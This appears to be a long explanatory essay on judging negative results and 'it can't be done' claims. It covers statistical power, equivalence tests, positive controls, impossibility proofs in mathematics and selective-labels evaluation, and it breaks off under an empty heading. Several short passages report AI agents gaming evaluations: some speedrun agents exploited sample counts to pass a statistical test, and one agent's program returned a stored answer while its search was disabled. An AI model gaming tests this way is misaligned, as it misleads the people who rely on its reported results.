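Prime Intellect says weaker models often treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad, while the stronger ones treated a negative result as applying only to the recipe they had tested. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting called β2 after the rest of its recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. One late retest saved 31 steps.

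### Was the test strong enough?

A reviewer can start by asking for a power calculation, which shows how large a sample the test needed. Suppose the smallest gain worth having is 2 percentage points of capacity, and individual cells vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. To compare two groups, the team needs

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

cells in each, where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the smallest gain that matters. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842, so the team needs 28 cells per group. With only eight, the power falls to 38%. A failure would then leave the idea at 0.30 even with perfect software, and the team should continue.

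The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of σ. Prime Intellect gave its agents a slightly too large estimate of the noise in the speedrun, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agents measured the noise themselves instead of relying on that figure. Those runs were concentrated near the top of the results, though this may be because better models do more things well.

Much of the noise came from the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. In 42 runs, the agents found that results still varied when they repeated a recipe with the same seed, but much less, so they could detect smaller differences between two recipes by comparing them on the same seed. If the seed contributes three times the standard deviation of the remaining noise and affects both recipes equally, one same-seed comparison is as informative as ten comparisons on different seeds.

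The stronger models also matched the number of seeds to the decision. They used three for borderline results and ran eight only when their noise estimates justified it, whereas weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one seed.

### Ruling out a gain that matters

A large sample makes a failure more informative, but the team still has to show that the result rules out a worthwhile gain. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that an ordinary significance test can only provide evidence that an effect exists, never that it is absent. Yet Harms and Lakens (2018) note in *Making 'null effects' informative* that researchers commonly use such tests to conclude that there is no effect.

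Repeating a weak test doesn't solve this. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises large replication projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication. Researchers can almost always meet that criterion by making both samples small enough.

An equivalence test checks whether the effect is too small to matter. The usual version, two one-sided tests, asks whether the data rule out both a gain of δ or more and a loss of δ or more. If $\hat d$ is the measured difference and SE its standard error, the result passes at the 5% level when

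$$\frac{\hat d + \delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\delta - \hat d}{SE} > 1.645$$

These values treat the variation between cells as known. Suppose the new routine appears to gain 0.3 points. With 28 cells per group, the standard error is 0.80 and the two ratios are 2.87 and 2.12, so the result passes. With eight cells per group, the standard error is 1.5, the ratios are 1.53 and 1.13, and a gain of 2 points remains possible. An ordinary significance test would show no significant effect in either case. A team deciding whether to stop needs only the second inequality, because it would stop whether the routine was useless or harmful.

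The choice of δ also needs scrutiny, because a team that picks it after seeing the data can make almost any result pass. The worked example in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* uses 0.20 standard deviations, following a convention for small effects. For a decision to stop, δ should depend on how much a gain would be worth. Small gains matter more when they can be combined, and Prime Intellect found that weaker models discarded improvements that were too small to set a record on their own.

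An experiment with broken software can easily pass an equivalence test. For example, if a battery charger never ran the new charging routine, the measured difference will be close to zero, and testing more cells will only make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion that the routine has no effect.

The test can also mislead if the measure averages gains and losses. Srinivasan and Paragiri describe two versions of their wildfire model whose overall scores differed by only 0.0007, which was within the noise. In the boreal forest regions, one version lowered the score by 0.086 and the other by only 0.004, while both improved it elsewhere. Both overall scores were also close to the original model's, so a researcher who saw only those might have concluded that neither change did much. The example comes from a single run, but a reviewer can easily ask for results by region or subgroup.

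### Could the test have succeeded?

A positive control is a test on a case where the right answer is already known. The battery team could run a charging routine that reliably preserves capacity, using the same charger and meter. If the cells show no benefit, something is wrong with the experiment, and its other failures are not evidence against the new idea. With less work, the team could test the analysis, but not the charger, by adding an artificial effect to the data. For instance, they could add 2 points to some cells' recorded capacities and check whether the analysis finds the difference.

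Kimi K3 used a control like this in the speedrun. It had tried SOAP, an optimiser (a method for adjusting a model's weights during training), and got a loss of 4.788, far worse than the usual family of methods, which got about 3.31. K3 then tested SOAP on a small problem with a known solution. After 400 steps, the simplest standard method had an error of 0.8%, but SOAP's was still 79%. K3 found that a fault in how the code handled a change of coordinates was making SOAP move almost at right angles to the correct direction.

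After K3 fixed the fault, the loss fell to 3.571, which was still worse than with the usual methods, so K3 rejected SOAP. The control gave K3 a much better reason for the same decision. SOAP might have done better with more tuning, which a simple control can't reveal.

A control can miss a bug if the new idea depends on code that the control never uses. A control can also be too easy to pass, because an experiment that detects a gain of 10 points may miss a gain of 2. The planted effect should therefore be about as small as the smallest gain that matters.

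Reviewers can test the researcher in the same way, by assigning a question with a known answer. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the research questions from 30 published studies and checked whether the agents rediscovered the findings. The best agent averaged 46.7 out of 100 on a score that combines the share of its claims that were correct with the share of the findings it recovered. The models date from 2025, so the score is a poor guide to current agents, but the mistakes are still instructive.

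One study found racial bias in language models' medical predictions. Its researchers removed every racial cue from patients' notes, then put back a single label and compared the predictions. The four agents added labels to notes that still contained other racial cues, so they had no baseline free of those cues. Two scored zero, and none scored above 34.2.

Results also varied greatly between attempts. On one question, an agent averaged 57.0 over three attempts with a standard deviation of 40.5, so a single failure by such an agent is weak evidence against an idea.

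### Having someone else build it

An independent reimplementation can catch bugs that the original programmer keeps missing. The second programmer should work from a description of the idea without seeing the original code, since copied code may contain the same bug. If one version works and the other doesn't, at least one is probably faulty, and the team can compare them step by step. But both can fail for the same reason if the description is wrong or they rely on the same faulty measurement.

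An agent's review of its own work is a poor substitute for a second implementation. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a program to check its work and then relied on it in every later review. The agent never verified that the program covered the original plan, and required experiments remained missing. Two copies of the same model may also misread a description in the same way, so it is better to have a different model or a person write the second implementation.

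### A record of what was varied

The reviewer also needs to know which versions of the idea the team tried, which settings it changed, which it held fixed and how long each test ran. This record shows whether the team tested the idea broadly or rejected it after trying one bad setting. It can't show a problem with a setting nobody thought to vary. A list of failed settings also isn't enough to support a claim that the idea can't work in any form.

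The record should include the code and logs, because a written summary may describe work that never happened. Fei and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts. The judge that saw only the transcript found 63.5% of the problems the experts had found, compared with 80.7% for a judge that could inspect all the files and run code, though the second judge also had more detailed instructions. Code can also be misleading, as in one run where an agent's program contained a real search for the answer, but the search was turned off by default and the program returned a stored answer instead.

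### Diagnosing the failure before reacting

*One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that makes an AI agent consider several explanations for a failure. If an experiment produces no measurements, SAGE tries to repair the code. Otherwise, a language model proposes three to five explanations, each a problem with either the method or the design of the experiment. A second model, instructed to be sceptical, scores how serious each problem is. A fixed rule then determines the response, which ranges from accepting the result to dropping the hypothesis.

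SAGE obtained at least one relevant measurement on 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for a version that reflected on each failure without SAGE's structure. The figures are 9 and 5 out of 10 when excluding the two topics where Ma and colleagues blame technical faults for the simpler version's failure. These results show that SAGE was better at getting experiments to run, but not that it identified the right cause of each failure.

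SAGE also has a rule against dropping a hypothesis because of a valid but weak result. If a model is at least 60% confident that the experiment produced valid evidence, SAGE refines the method instead. This helps preserve honest negative findings, but it makes little sense as a general stopping rule, because a failure in a sound experiment is the strongest reason to stop.

SAGE dropped hypotheses on only two topics. The recorded causes included a "phantom run" on both topics and a lack of usable data on one. These failures were therefore little or no evidence against the hypotheses. SAGE also stores rejected hypotheses and steers the agent away from similar ones, so a bug could make the agent avoid a good idea for the rest of the project.

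### How much checking to buy

If the charging test was a pilot, the team must decide whether to begin the monthly work in the earlier example, where each month costs 1 and success is worth 20. At a probability of 0.29, the team should work for one month and stop if that month's work fails. This plan has an expected profit of 0.16.

If the team checks the software first, there is a 39% chance of finding it sound, and the team should then stop. There is a 61% chance of finding it broken, which returns the probability to 0.4 and makes the work worth 1.14. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.69, so a perfectly reliable check is worth 0.53, or about half a month's work.

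The check is worth far more if the team can repair the software and repeat the pilot. The repaired pilot would succeed 35% of the time. A success would raise the probability that the idea is right to 0.91 and make the work worth about 12. The check would then be worth about 2.4, minus the cost of any repair and repeat. If only one first version in twenty were broken, the check would be worth about 0.3. A quick control would probably still be worthwhile, but a complete reimplementation might not be.

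Checks also miss faults. If a review catches only half of all broken versions and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the idea is right falls to 0.24, barely below the threshold. The team should then stop unless another check would take little time or money.

A team can mislead itself by repeating a failed test until it passes. Even with sound software, a worthless idea has a 5% chance of passing each time, and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The team should decide in advance how many repeats to allow, and check a success as carefully as a failure. In earlier speedruns, some agents exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test. Prime Intellect now requires eight runs on seeds the agent can't change, with a margin that would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

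## Claims that a line cannot succeed

Suppose the battery team checks its charger, tests enough cells and still finds no gain from its coatings. It could report that its coatings haven't worked, or it could make an infeasibility claim by saying that coatings can't work. The infeasibility claim matters to many more people because, if true, it gives all other laboratories a reason to stop, while a report of failure gives them only some reason for doubt. The detector agent made an infeasibility claim when it argued, after six weak tests, that no detector could exist.

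### One success against every possible attempt

To show that something can be done, it is enough to do it once. To show that it can't be done, someone has to rule out every possible attempt, including those nobody has thought of. If *S*(*x*) means that approach *x* succeeds, the two statements are

$$\exists x\, S(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\, \neg S(x)$$

and a single working *x* proves one and refutes the other.

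For example, the multiplication method taught in school multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, so two *n*-digit numbers take *n*² small multiplications. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, writes that mathematicians had suspected since antiquity that no method could be faster. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov presented this idea as a formal conjecture at a seminar. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, refuted it within a week.

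To multiply 12 by 34, Karatsuba's method first finds 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 4 = 8. The school method would need two more multiplications, 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, but only their sum matters. Karatsuba got that sum from one multiplication, (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21, by subtracting the 3 and the 8 to leave 10. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. The method can split longer numbers in half repeatedly, with the same saving each time. For two 1,024-digit numbers, the school method takes 1,048,576 small multiplications and Karatsuba's takes 59,049.

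Mathematicians can sometimes prove a universal claim by reasoning about all possible attempts at once. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 of them as counterexamples. Most of the rest are general proofs. Experimenters don't have this option, because the failure of a hundred coatings doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

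### What would verify or refute each claim

People say "it can't be done" on very different grounds, and a reviewer needs to know which grounds they have.

| Claim | What would verify it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No method can do this (proof of impossibility) | A correct proof whose definitions match the real problem | A gap in the proof, or one working example |
| No method in this family can do this (proof about a family) | A correct proof, and a clear rule for which methods belong to the family | A gap in the proof, or a working method from inside the family |
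| At this rate it will never happen (extrapolated trend) | A reason why the trend must continue, and past forecasts that came true | Results that leave the trend |
| We tried everything | A complete list of the possibilities, with a sound test of each | An untried approach that works, or a fault in one of the tests |
| Not with these resources | A minimum cost that exceeds the budget | Someone doing it within the budget |

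Extrapolating a trend usually means assuming that people will keep working in the same way. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) introduced a set of competition problems for testing language models. It calculated that, on the existing trend, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to solve 40% of them, and called this impractical. The next year a Google model with about 5 × 10¹¹ parameters solved half. Google had trained it further on mathematical text and used its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. The calculation may have been right for models that changed only in parameter count.

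"We tried everything" is almost never literally true, though it can be when there are only ten compounds to test. Otherwise the best case is that the failed attempts were a random sample of all the possible approaches and every test was perfect. If *n* such attempts all fail, the share of approaches that work could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If six ideas are picked independently and at random from a line of research and all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of ideas that would succeed is 39%. After sixty failures, it is 4.9%. Real failures rule out less, because researchers don't pick ideas at random and one person's ideas tend to resemble each other.

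A claim that a line cannot succeed for lack of resources needs to state a budget and a date. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked for years toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. OpenAI's model proved the conjecture in the October release. Leech and colleagues put the average computing cost of a result in that release very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Anyone who said a few years earlier that such a proof was beyond their department's means would probably have been right, but the claim would no longer hold.

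### The perceptron proofs

The best-known dispute over an infeasibility claim concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed what such machines can compute.

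One limit is easy to prove. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*, it must satisfy

$$0 \le t, \qquad w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

The two middle conditions make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*. The last condition therefore fails, so no weights can work, including those nobody has tried.

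A network with a second layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and a final unit fires when the first does and the second doesn't. The impossibility proof remains correct, but it applies only to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights.

Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about learning in deeper networks, only what they called "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. Doubt was reasonable in 1969, when there was no widely used way to train deeper networks. But the theorems did not support that judgement, and a reader who found both in the same book could easily assume they did.

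Many readers apparently took the proofs in Minsky and Papert's book to mean that neural networks could make no further progress and that the field had to abandon them, as Olazaran (1996) reports in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*. The book's effect is less clear. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a textbook chapter, holds that this misreading led to a near-complete abandonment of neural network research for over a decade. Olazaran puts more weight on the rise of symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit rules and was then gaining money and authority. On this account, the official reading of the proofs resulted from symbolic AI's success.

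Papert told a similar story as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website. Two sisters, one natural and one artificial, live happily until the rich Lord DARPA, named for the American military's research agency, comes to the throne. The artificial sister wants all of DARPA's money, so she sends Minsky and Papert to kill her sister with a book.

Some facts favour Olazaran's version. The controversy began in the late 1950s, long before the book, and some researchers went on working on neural networks through the 1970s. However, Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, and anyone who assumes this will find social causes in any case they study. The book probably gave a respectable reason for rejecting neural networks to people who already had other reasons, and nobody has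 separated its effect from theirs.

### A speed limit that nobody had proved

After Karatsuba, mathematicians kept finding faster ways to multiply. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced the number of steps to about *n* log *n* log log *n* and predicted that someone would reach *n* log *n*. Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* presented a method that did so in 2019. A news article about it was headlined *Multiplication hits the speed limit* (2019), but *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers*, from CNRS, the French research agency that employed van der Hoeven, notes that no one had yet proved that a faster method is impossible.

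In October 2026 OpenAI published an integer multiplication algorithm that takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarks that most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true", whereas experts had believed this one was false.

Researchers believed that *n* log *n* could not be beaten because the records had approached it for decades in ever smaller steps, and because they thought they had tried everything. The records would follow that trend if *n* log *n* were a floor, but also if everyone had been improving one family of methods that happened to go no lower.

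How much the refutation matters depends on the goal. For numbers a trillion bits long, the factor that OpenAI's algorithm saves differs from 1 by less than one part in 10⁵⁴, before counting any overhead. A team trying to speed up multiplication on real computers can ignore that saving. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects their ideas to lead to some. For a theorist, the gain is enormous. Harvey calculates that it is exponentially larger than the improvements that led from the 1971 method to *n* log *n*.

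Experts can also be too hopeful. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^ω steps for some exponent ω. The school method has an exponent of 3, and ω can't be below 2 because the answer has *n*² entries. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω is 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Anyone looking for a method with exponent 2.1 now has a reason to stop.

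These cases don't show how often experts are wrong about what is possible, because people tend to talk about the surprises. The October release also confirmed conjectures that nobody had seriously doubted.

### What a checked proof covers

The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, has a similar history. Since 1965 the standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, has taken about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. OpenAI improved on this very slightly in October. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that on 24 November OpenAI proved the minimum is about *N* times the square root of log *N*, to within a factor of an arbitrarily small power of log *N*. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

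The theorem is about linear circuits, which take the samples as input. Each gate multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results. A circuit's size is its number of gates.

There was already a proof that *N* log *N* was the best possible order in a narrower model. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved it for circuits in which no constant is larger than one in absolute value. To see how, write each value in the circuit as a row of *N* coefficients, and keep track of the largest determinant that any *N* of the rows can form, ignoring signs. The samples alone give 1. With constants no larger than one, each new gate can at most double the figure. The Fourier transform, in its usual unscaled form, has a determinant of size *N*^(*N*/2), so a circuit with *g* gates needs

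$$2^g \ge N^{N/2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g \ge \tfrac{N}{2}\log_2 N$$

If the constants can be as large as *c*, a gate can multiply the figure by 2*c*, and the bound shrinks by a factor of log₂(2*c*). With no limit on *c*, the bound disappears. Morgenstern's theorem is still true, and it implies that OpenAI's circuits must use larger and larger constants as signals get longer.

OpenAI's own bound drops that restriction but keeps the rest of the model. It counts only gates, but Maier points out that on a real computer, moving data and reading memory take most of the time, and huge constants can ruin the accuracy. For a signal of a million samples, the logarithm of the length is roughly 20, so replacing it with its square root would cut the work four- or fivefold at most, before any overheads. The circuit must also give the right answer for every signal, but engineers who know that a signal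 contains only a few strong frequencies already have faster methods.

A proof that something is impossible can depend on a single condition. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the proofs apply in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant, which small circuits can compute. Theorists had long treated this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. But P ≠ NP concerns computation of every kind, and it remains open.

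Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the formal statement has the meaning people take it to have. Harvey wanted a Lean proof of the multiplication result and an expert to check its definitions and main theorem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the October release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

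Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) is an example of such a check. OpenAI's matrix paper includes a lower bound on the size of a network that can tell whether a list contains repeats. The Lean version covered one special type of network but not ordinary circuits of logic gates, so the auditors wrote a formal proof connecting the two. They also built a network of moderate size that does the task, which rules out the possibility that the bound is true only because no network in the model can do it.

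### Why a false claim is tempting

Claiming that a line of research cannot succeed is a way to end it with little effort. A researcher who reports a success has to give others something to try, but one who reports that success is impossible does not, so anyone who wants to show otherwise has to do the work that the claimant gave up. The claim also moves the blame from the researcher to the problem. A researcher who found nothing because they ran out of ideas can report that there is nothing to find, which sounds like a discovery.

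If people believe a claim that a line of research cannot succeed, they stop pursuing it, so nobody finds out if the claim is wrong. Olazaran describes how, once a scientific controversy closes, the winning side acquires students, funding and textbooks, and the losers find it harder each year to make their view seem plausible. None of this requires dishonesty, since a tired researcher who has run out of ideas can sincerely believe that there are none left to find.

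### Reviewing a claim

A reviewer should begin by asking for a statement precise enough to be false, such as "No oxide coating between 5 and 50 nanometres thick, applied with this machine, saves 2 percentage points of capacity over 500 charges", rather than "Coatings don't work". Minsky and Papert open *Perceptrons* by complaining that when people use words such as "parallel" and "local" without a fixed meaning, the machine they describe "belongs to mythology rather than science".

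The next question is whether the claim, if true, would make the project's goal impossible or only rule out one way of reaching it. The battery team wants longer-lasting batteries, so even a perfect proof about oxide coatings would rule out only one method. Rosenblatt's supporters wanted machines that learn to recognise patterns, and a theorem about one layer of weights did not rule out using two layers.

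The precise statement also helps in listing untried alternatives, because each of its conditions can be dropped in turn. For the battery team, the alternatives include other materials, thicker coats, a different machine and combinations with a new electrolyte. The perceptron proof does not apply if more than one layer is allowed, and Morgenstern's does not apply if constants above one are allowed. Listing the conditions also helps to explain a success that seemed impossible. Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper relied on earlier work without discussing why it could do so "despite impossibility results". A clear explanation would have included which conditions of those results the new proof avoids.

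Someone other than the claimant should look for a counterexample, with time set aside and some credit for finding one. Kolmogorov prompted such a search without arranging it, by stating his conjecture to a room full of students. A failed search supports the claim more when the searcher is better. Suppose the reviewer thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. If a searcher who would find an existing counterexample half the time finds none, the probability rises to 82%. If the searcher would find it only one time in ten, the probability rises only to 72%. A second copy of the AI model that made the claim may be closer to the weaker searcher, since it is likely to think of the same things.

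If the same person or system makes many such claims, the reviewer can measure how often they are wrong by mixing in tasks that the reviewer, but not the claimant, knows to be solvable or impossible. Suppose an agent gets 20 solvable tasks and 20 impossible ones, and declares 6 of the solvable and 18 of the impossible ones infeasible. At those rates, if half of its real tasks are impossible, its infeasibility claims will be right 75% of the time. If only a fifth are impossible, the figure falls to 43%. These are rough estimates, because 6 errors in 20 solvable tasks are compatible with a true error rate from 12% to 54%.

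Evaluations need both possible and impossible tasks, because an agent that never gives up, or one that calls everything impossible, would get a perfect score if tested on only one kind. Proof checkers likewise need to be tested on both theorems they should accept and theorems they should reject. A blogger called Ikesan, who rebuilt the Fourier proof on a home computer, also gave the checker an altered theorem with the exponent 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the checker rejected it.

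Solvable tasks are fairly easy to find, since researchers have finished work that they haven't yet published. Impossible ones are harder to find outside mathematics, but a reviewer can make them, for example by randomly shuffling the labels in a dataset so that no detector can predict the labels of new cases better than chance. The reviewer can't use tasks that experts merely believe to be impossible. Someone writing a test in September 2026 might well have included multiplying in fewer than *n* log *n* steps as an impossible task, and would have marked the right answer wrong.

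## Outcomes seen only for the lines that continue

A reviewer who sets tasks with known answers can count how often an agent wrongly gives up. But most laboratories have only their own past decisions to learn from, and nobody knows the right answer for the lines they dropped. Courts have the same problem with bail. When a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, the court learns whether the defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them.

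Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They asked whether a computer program could predict defendants' behaviour better than judges do. The defendants with known outcomes are a poor sample for this test because judges chose whom to release.

### The set-up

For each line of research, let *X* be everything in the record when someone decides whether to continue, such as the results so far and the months worked. Let *U* be what the people deciding know but haven't recorded. *D* is 1 if they continue and 0 if they stop. *Y*(1) is 1 if the line would succeed with continued work and 0 if it wouldn't. Every line has a value of *Y*(1), but the record includes it only when *D* = 1.

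An evaluator wants to know how often lines with a given record would succeed if they all continued. That rate is an average over the continued and the dropped lines:

$$P(Y(1)=1\mid X) = P(Y(1)=1\mid X,D=1)\,P(D=1\mid X) + P(Y(1)=1\mid X,D=0)\,P(D=0\mid X)$$

The record supplies everything here except $P(Y(1)=1\mid X,D=0)$, the rate at which the dropped lines would have succeeded. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained on the known outcomes estimates only $P(Y(1)=1\mid X,D=1)$. This is the success rate for lines that somebody has already judged worth continuing.

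An evaluator who had both *X* and *U* could match each dropped line with continued lines that had the same values of both. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) gives the two conditions this requires. Among cases with the same *X* and *U*, the decision must be independent of the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of continuing (overlap). In practice the evaluator doesn't have *U* and can match only on *X*, so the resulting estimates can be badly wrong.

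### A hundred lines that look alike

Suppose a battery company has 100 lines of research with nearly identical records. A manager continues 50 of them and drops the other 50. Of the 50 that continue, 20 succeed.

A model fitted to these results gives every such line a 40% chance of success, so it predicts 20 successes among the 50 dropped lines. But the manager had seen bad signs that nobody recorded, such as coatings that flaked when someone picked up the cell. Only 10% of the dropped lines would have succeeded, so the company would get 5 successes from reviving them all, not the predicted 20.

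The company can't see the dropped lines' 10% success rate. It knows only that they would have produced between 0 and 50 successes, so continuing every line would have succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. The true figure is 25%. More data of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, because a thousand lines with the same proportions would give the same percentages.

The battery company can still test a stricter stopping rule on its existing records, but not a more lenient one. If the stricter rule would have stopped 15 of the 50 continued lines, and 3 of those 15 succeeded, the company knows it would have lost 3 successes and avoided further work on 12 lines that did not succeed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the same limit when working for a small-loans company that wanted to know whether a program could improve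 on its loan officers. D'Amour could look up whether borrowers repaid loans that the officers had approved and the program would have refused, but there were no repayment records for loans that the officers had refused and the program would have approved.

This difference may also affect the decisions themselves. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* suggests that judges and lenders may be too harsh because nobody can observe the mistakes that harshness causes. A research manager has a similar reason to stop doubtful lines, since nobody can observe whether a stopped line would have succeeded.

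### Filling in the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is imputation, which fills each missing outcome with a guess. The company could use the model's 40% for each dropped line, which assumes that dropped and continued lines with the same record are equally promising. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Methods that give extra weight to the continued lines most like the dropped ones also rely on it. In the example the assumption is false, and the estimate is 40% when the true rate is 25%.

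The company could instead count every dropped line as a failure, which gives 20%. That happens to be closer, but it makes the manager's stops correct by definition. A model trained on these labels would partly learn which lines the manager tends to drop, and an evaluator who used them could never find a premature stop.

### Comparing a strict manager with a patient one

People decide similar cases differently, which provides some of the missing information. Suppose the company has a second, more patient manager and randomly splits 200 similar lines equally between the two.

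| | Strict manager | Patient manager |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | 50 | 80 |
| Succeeded | 20 | 24 |
| Failed | 30 | 56 |
| Dropped, outcome unknown | 50 | 20 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, tests a new rule against the strict manager using the patient manager's larger set of known outcomes, so no missing outcomes have to be guessed. The rule ranks the patient manager's 80 continued lines by their records and drops the 30 least promising, leaving 50, the same number the strict manager continued. If 22 of those 50 succeeded, the rule did better than the strict manager, who had 20 successes.

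The method depends on random assignment, or something close to it, so that the two managers' lines are equally good on average. It also tests the rule in combination with the patient manager, who had already removed 20 lines before the rule was applied. The rule alone might have continued some of those 20. Contraction can't test a rule that would continue more lines than the most patient manager did.

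Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied this kind of reasoning to bail, using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These gains were only simulated, and no court used the algorithm to decide whom to release.

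If the company only wants to compare its two managers, it can do so exactly. D'Amour explains a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues that covers this case. Random assignment gives each manager's hundred lines the same number of viable ones on average. Call that number *V*. The strict manager missed *V* − 20 of them and the patient manager missed *V* − 24. Whatever *V* is, the patient manager missed four fewer but continued 26 more lines that failed. Patience was worthwhile if a success, after its own costs, is worth more than 6.5 times what a failed line wastes.

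### Using the manager as an instrument

Economists would call the choice of manager an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Chen and colleagues list three conditions. Managers must differ in how readily they continue similar lines. Which manager a line gets must be unrelated to its unrecorded features and its prospects. The manager must affect what the company observes only through the decision to continue or stop.

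Under one more assumption, Chen and colleagues show that the overall success rate can be calculated exactly. With two managers, their formula reduces to

$$\frac{\text{difference in successes}}{\text{difference in lines continued}} = \frac{24-20}{80-50} = 13.3\%$$

This can't be the success rate for all the lines, because 24 of the patient manager's hundred have already succeeded. The extra assumption, that the manager's effect on a line's survival is uncorrelated with the line's unrecorded prospects, must therefore be false here. It fails because both managers continue the best-looking lines and disagree mainly about doubtful ones. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer "overly strong".

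The 13.3% is still useful if the patient manager would continue every line that the strict one would, because it is then the success rate of the 30 lines that only the patient manager would continue. A company deciding whether its strict manager should be a little more patient needs this figure more than the average for all lines.

### Settling for a range

Random assignment narrows the range even without the extra assumption. The patient manager's record shows that at least 24 of every 100 lines would succeed and at least 56 would fail. If every line were continued, between 24% and 44% would succeed, compared with a range of 20% to 70% from the strict manager's record alone.

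The two ends of the range can come from different managers. If 25 of the strict manager's lines had succeeded, the company could have combined those successes with the patient manager's 56 failures to get a range of 25% to 44%. D'Amour notes that Ben-Michael and colleagues' bounds do better than contraction because they combine records from different decision-makers, while contraction relies on the single most lenient one.

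Comparing two rules directly can narrow the range much further. Suppose a proposed rule would continue the same 50 lines as the strict manager plus 10 of those the manager dropped. Count a decision as right if it continues a viable line or drops a hopeless one. The manager made between 20 and 70 right decisions, and so would the rule. The two agree about 90 of the lines, so on those they are right or wrong together. They differ on only 10, so the rule can be at most 10 decisions better or worse. Subtracting one range from the other ignores this agreement and gives a much wider range, from 50 decisions worse to 50 better. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, developed a general method for cancelling shared uncertainty like this.

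Even a wide range may allow a firm conclusion. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms judged on fairness as well as accuracy. They show that the known outcomes are sometimes enough to identify an alternative that is better than the current algorithm whatever the missing outcomes are. For example, if the strict manager continued 12 lines with a particular weakness on record and all 12 failed, a rule that dropped those 12 and otherwise copied the manager would have done better, regardless of how the 50 lines the manager dropped would have turned out.

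### When everyone would have stopped

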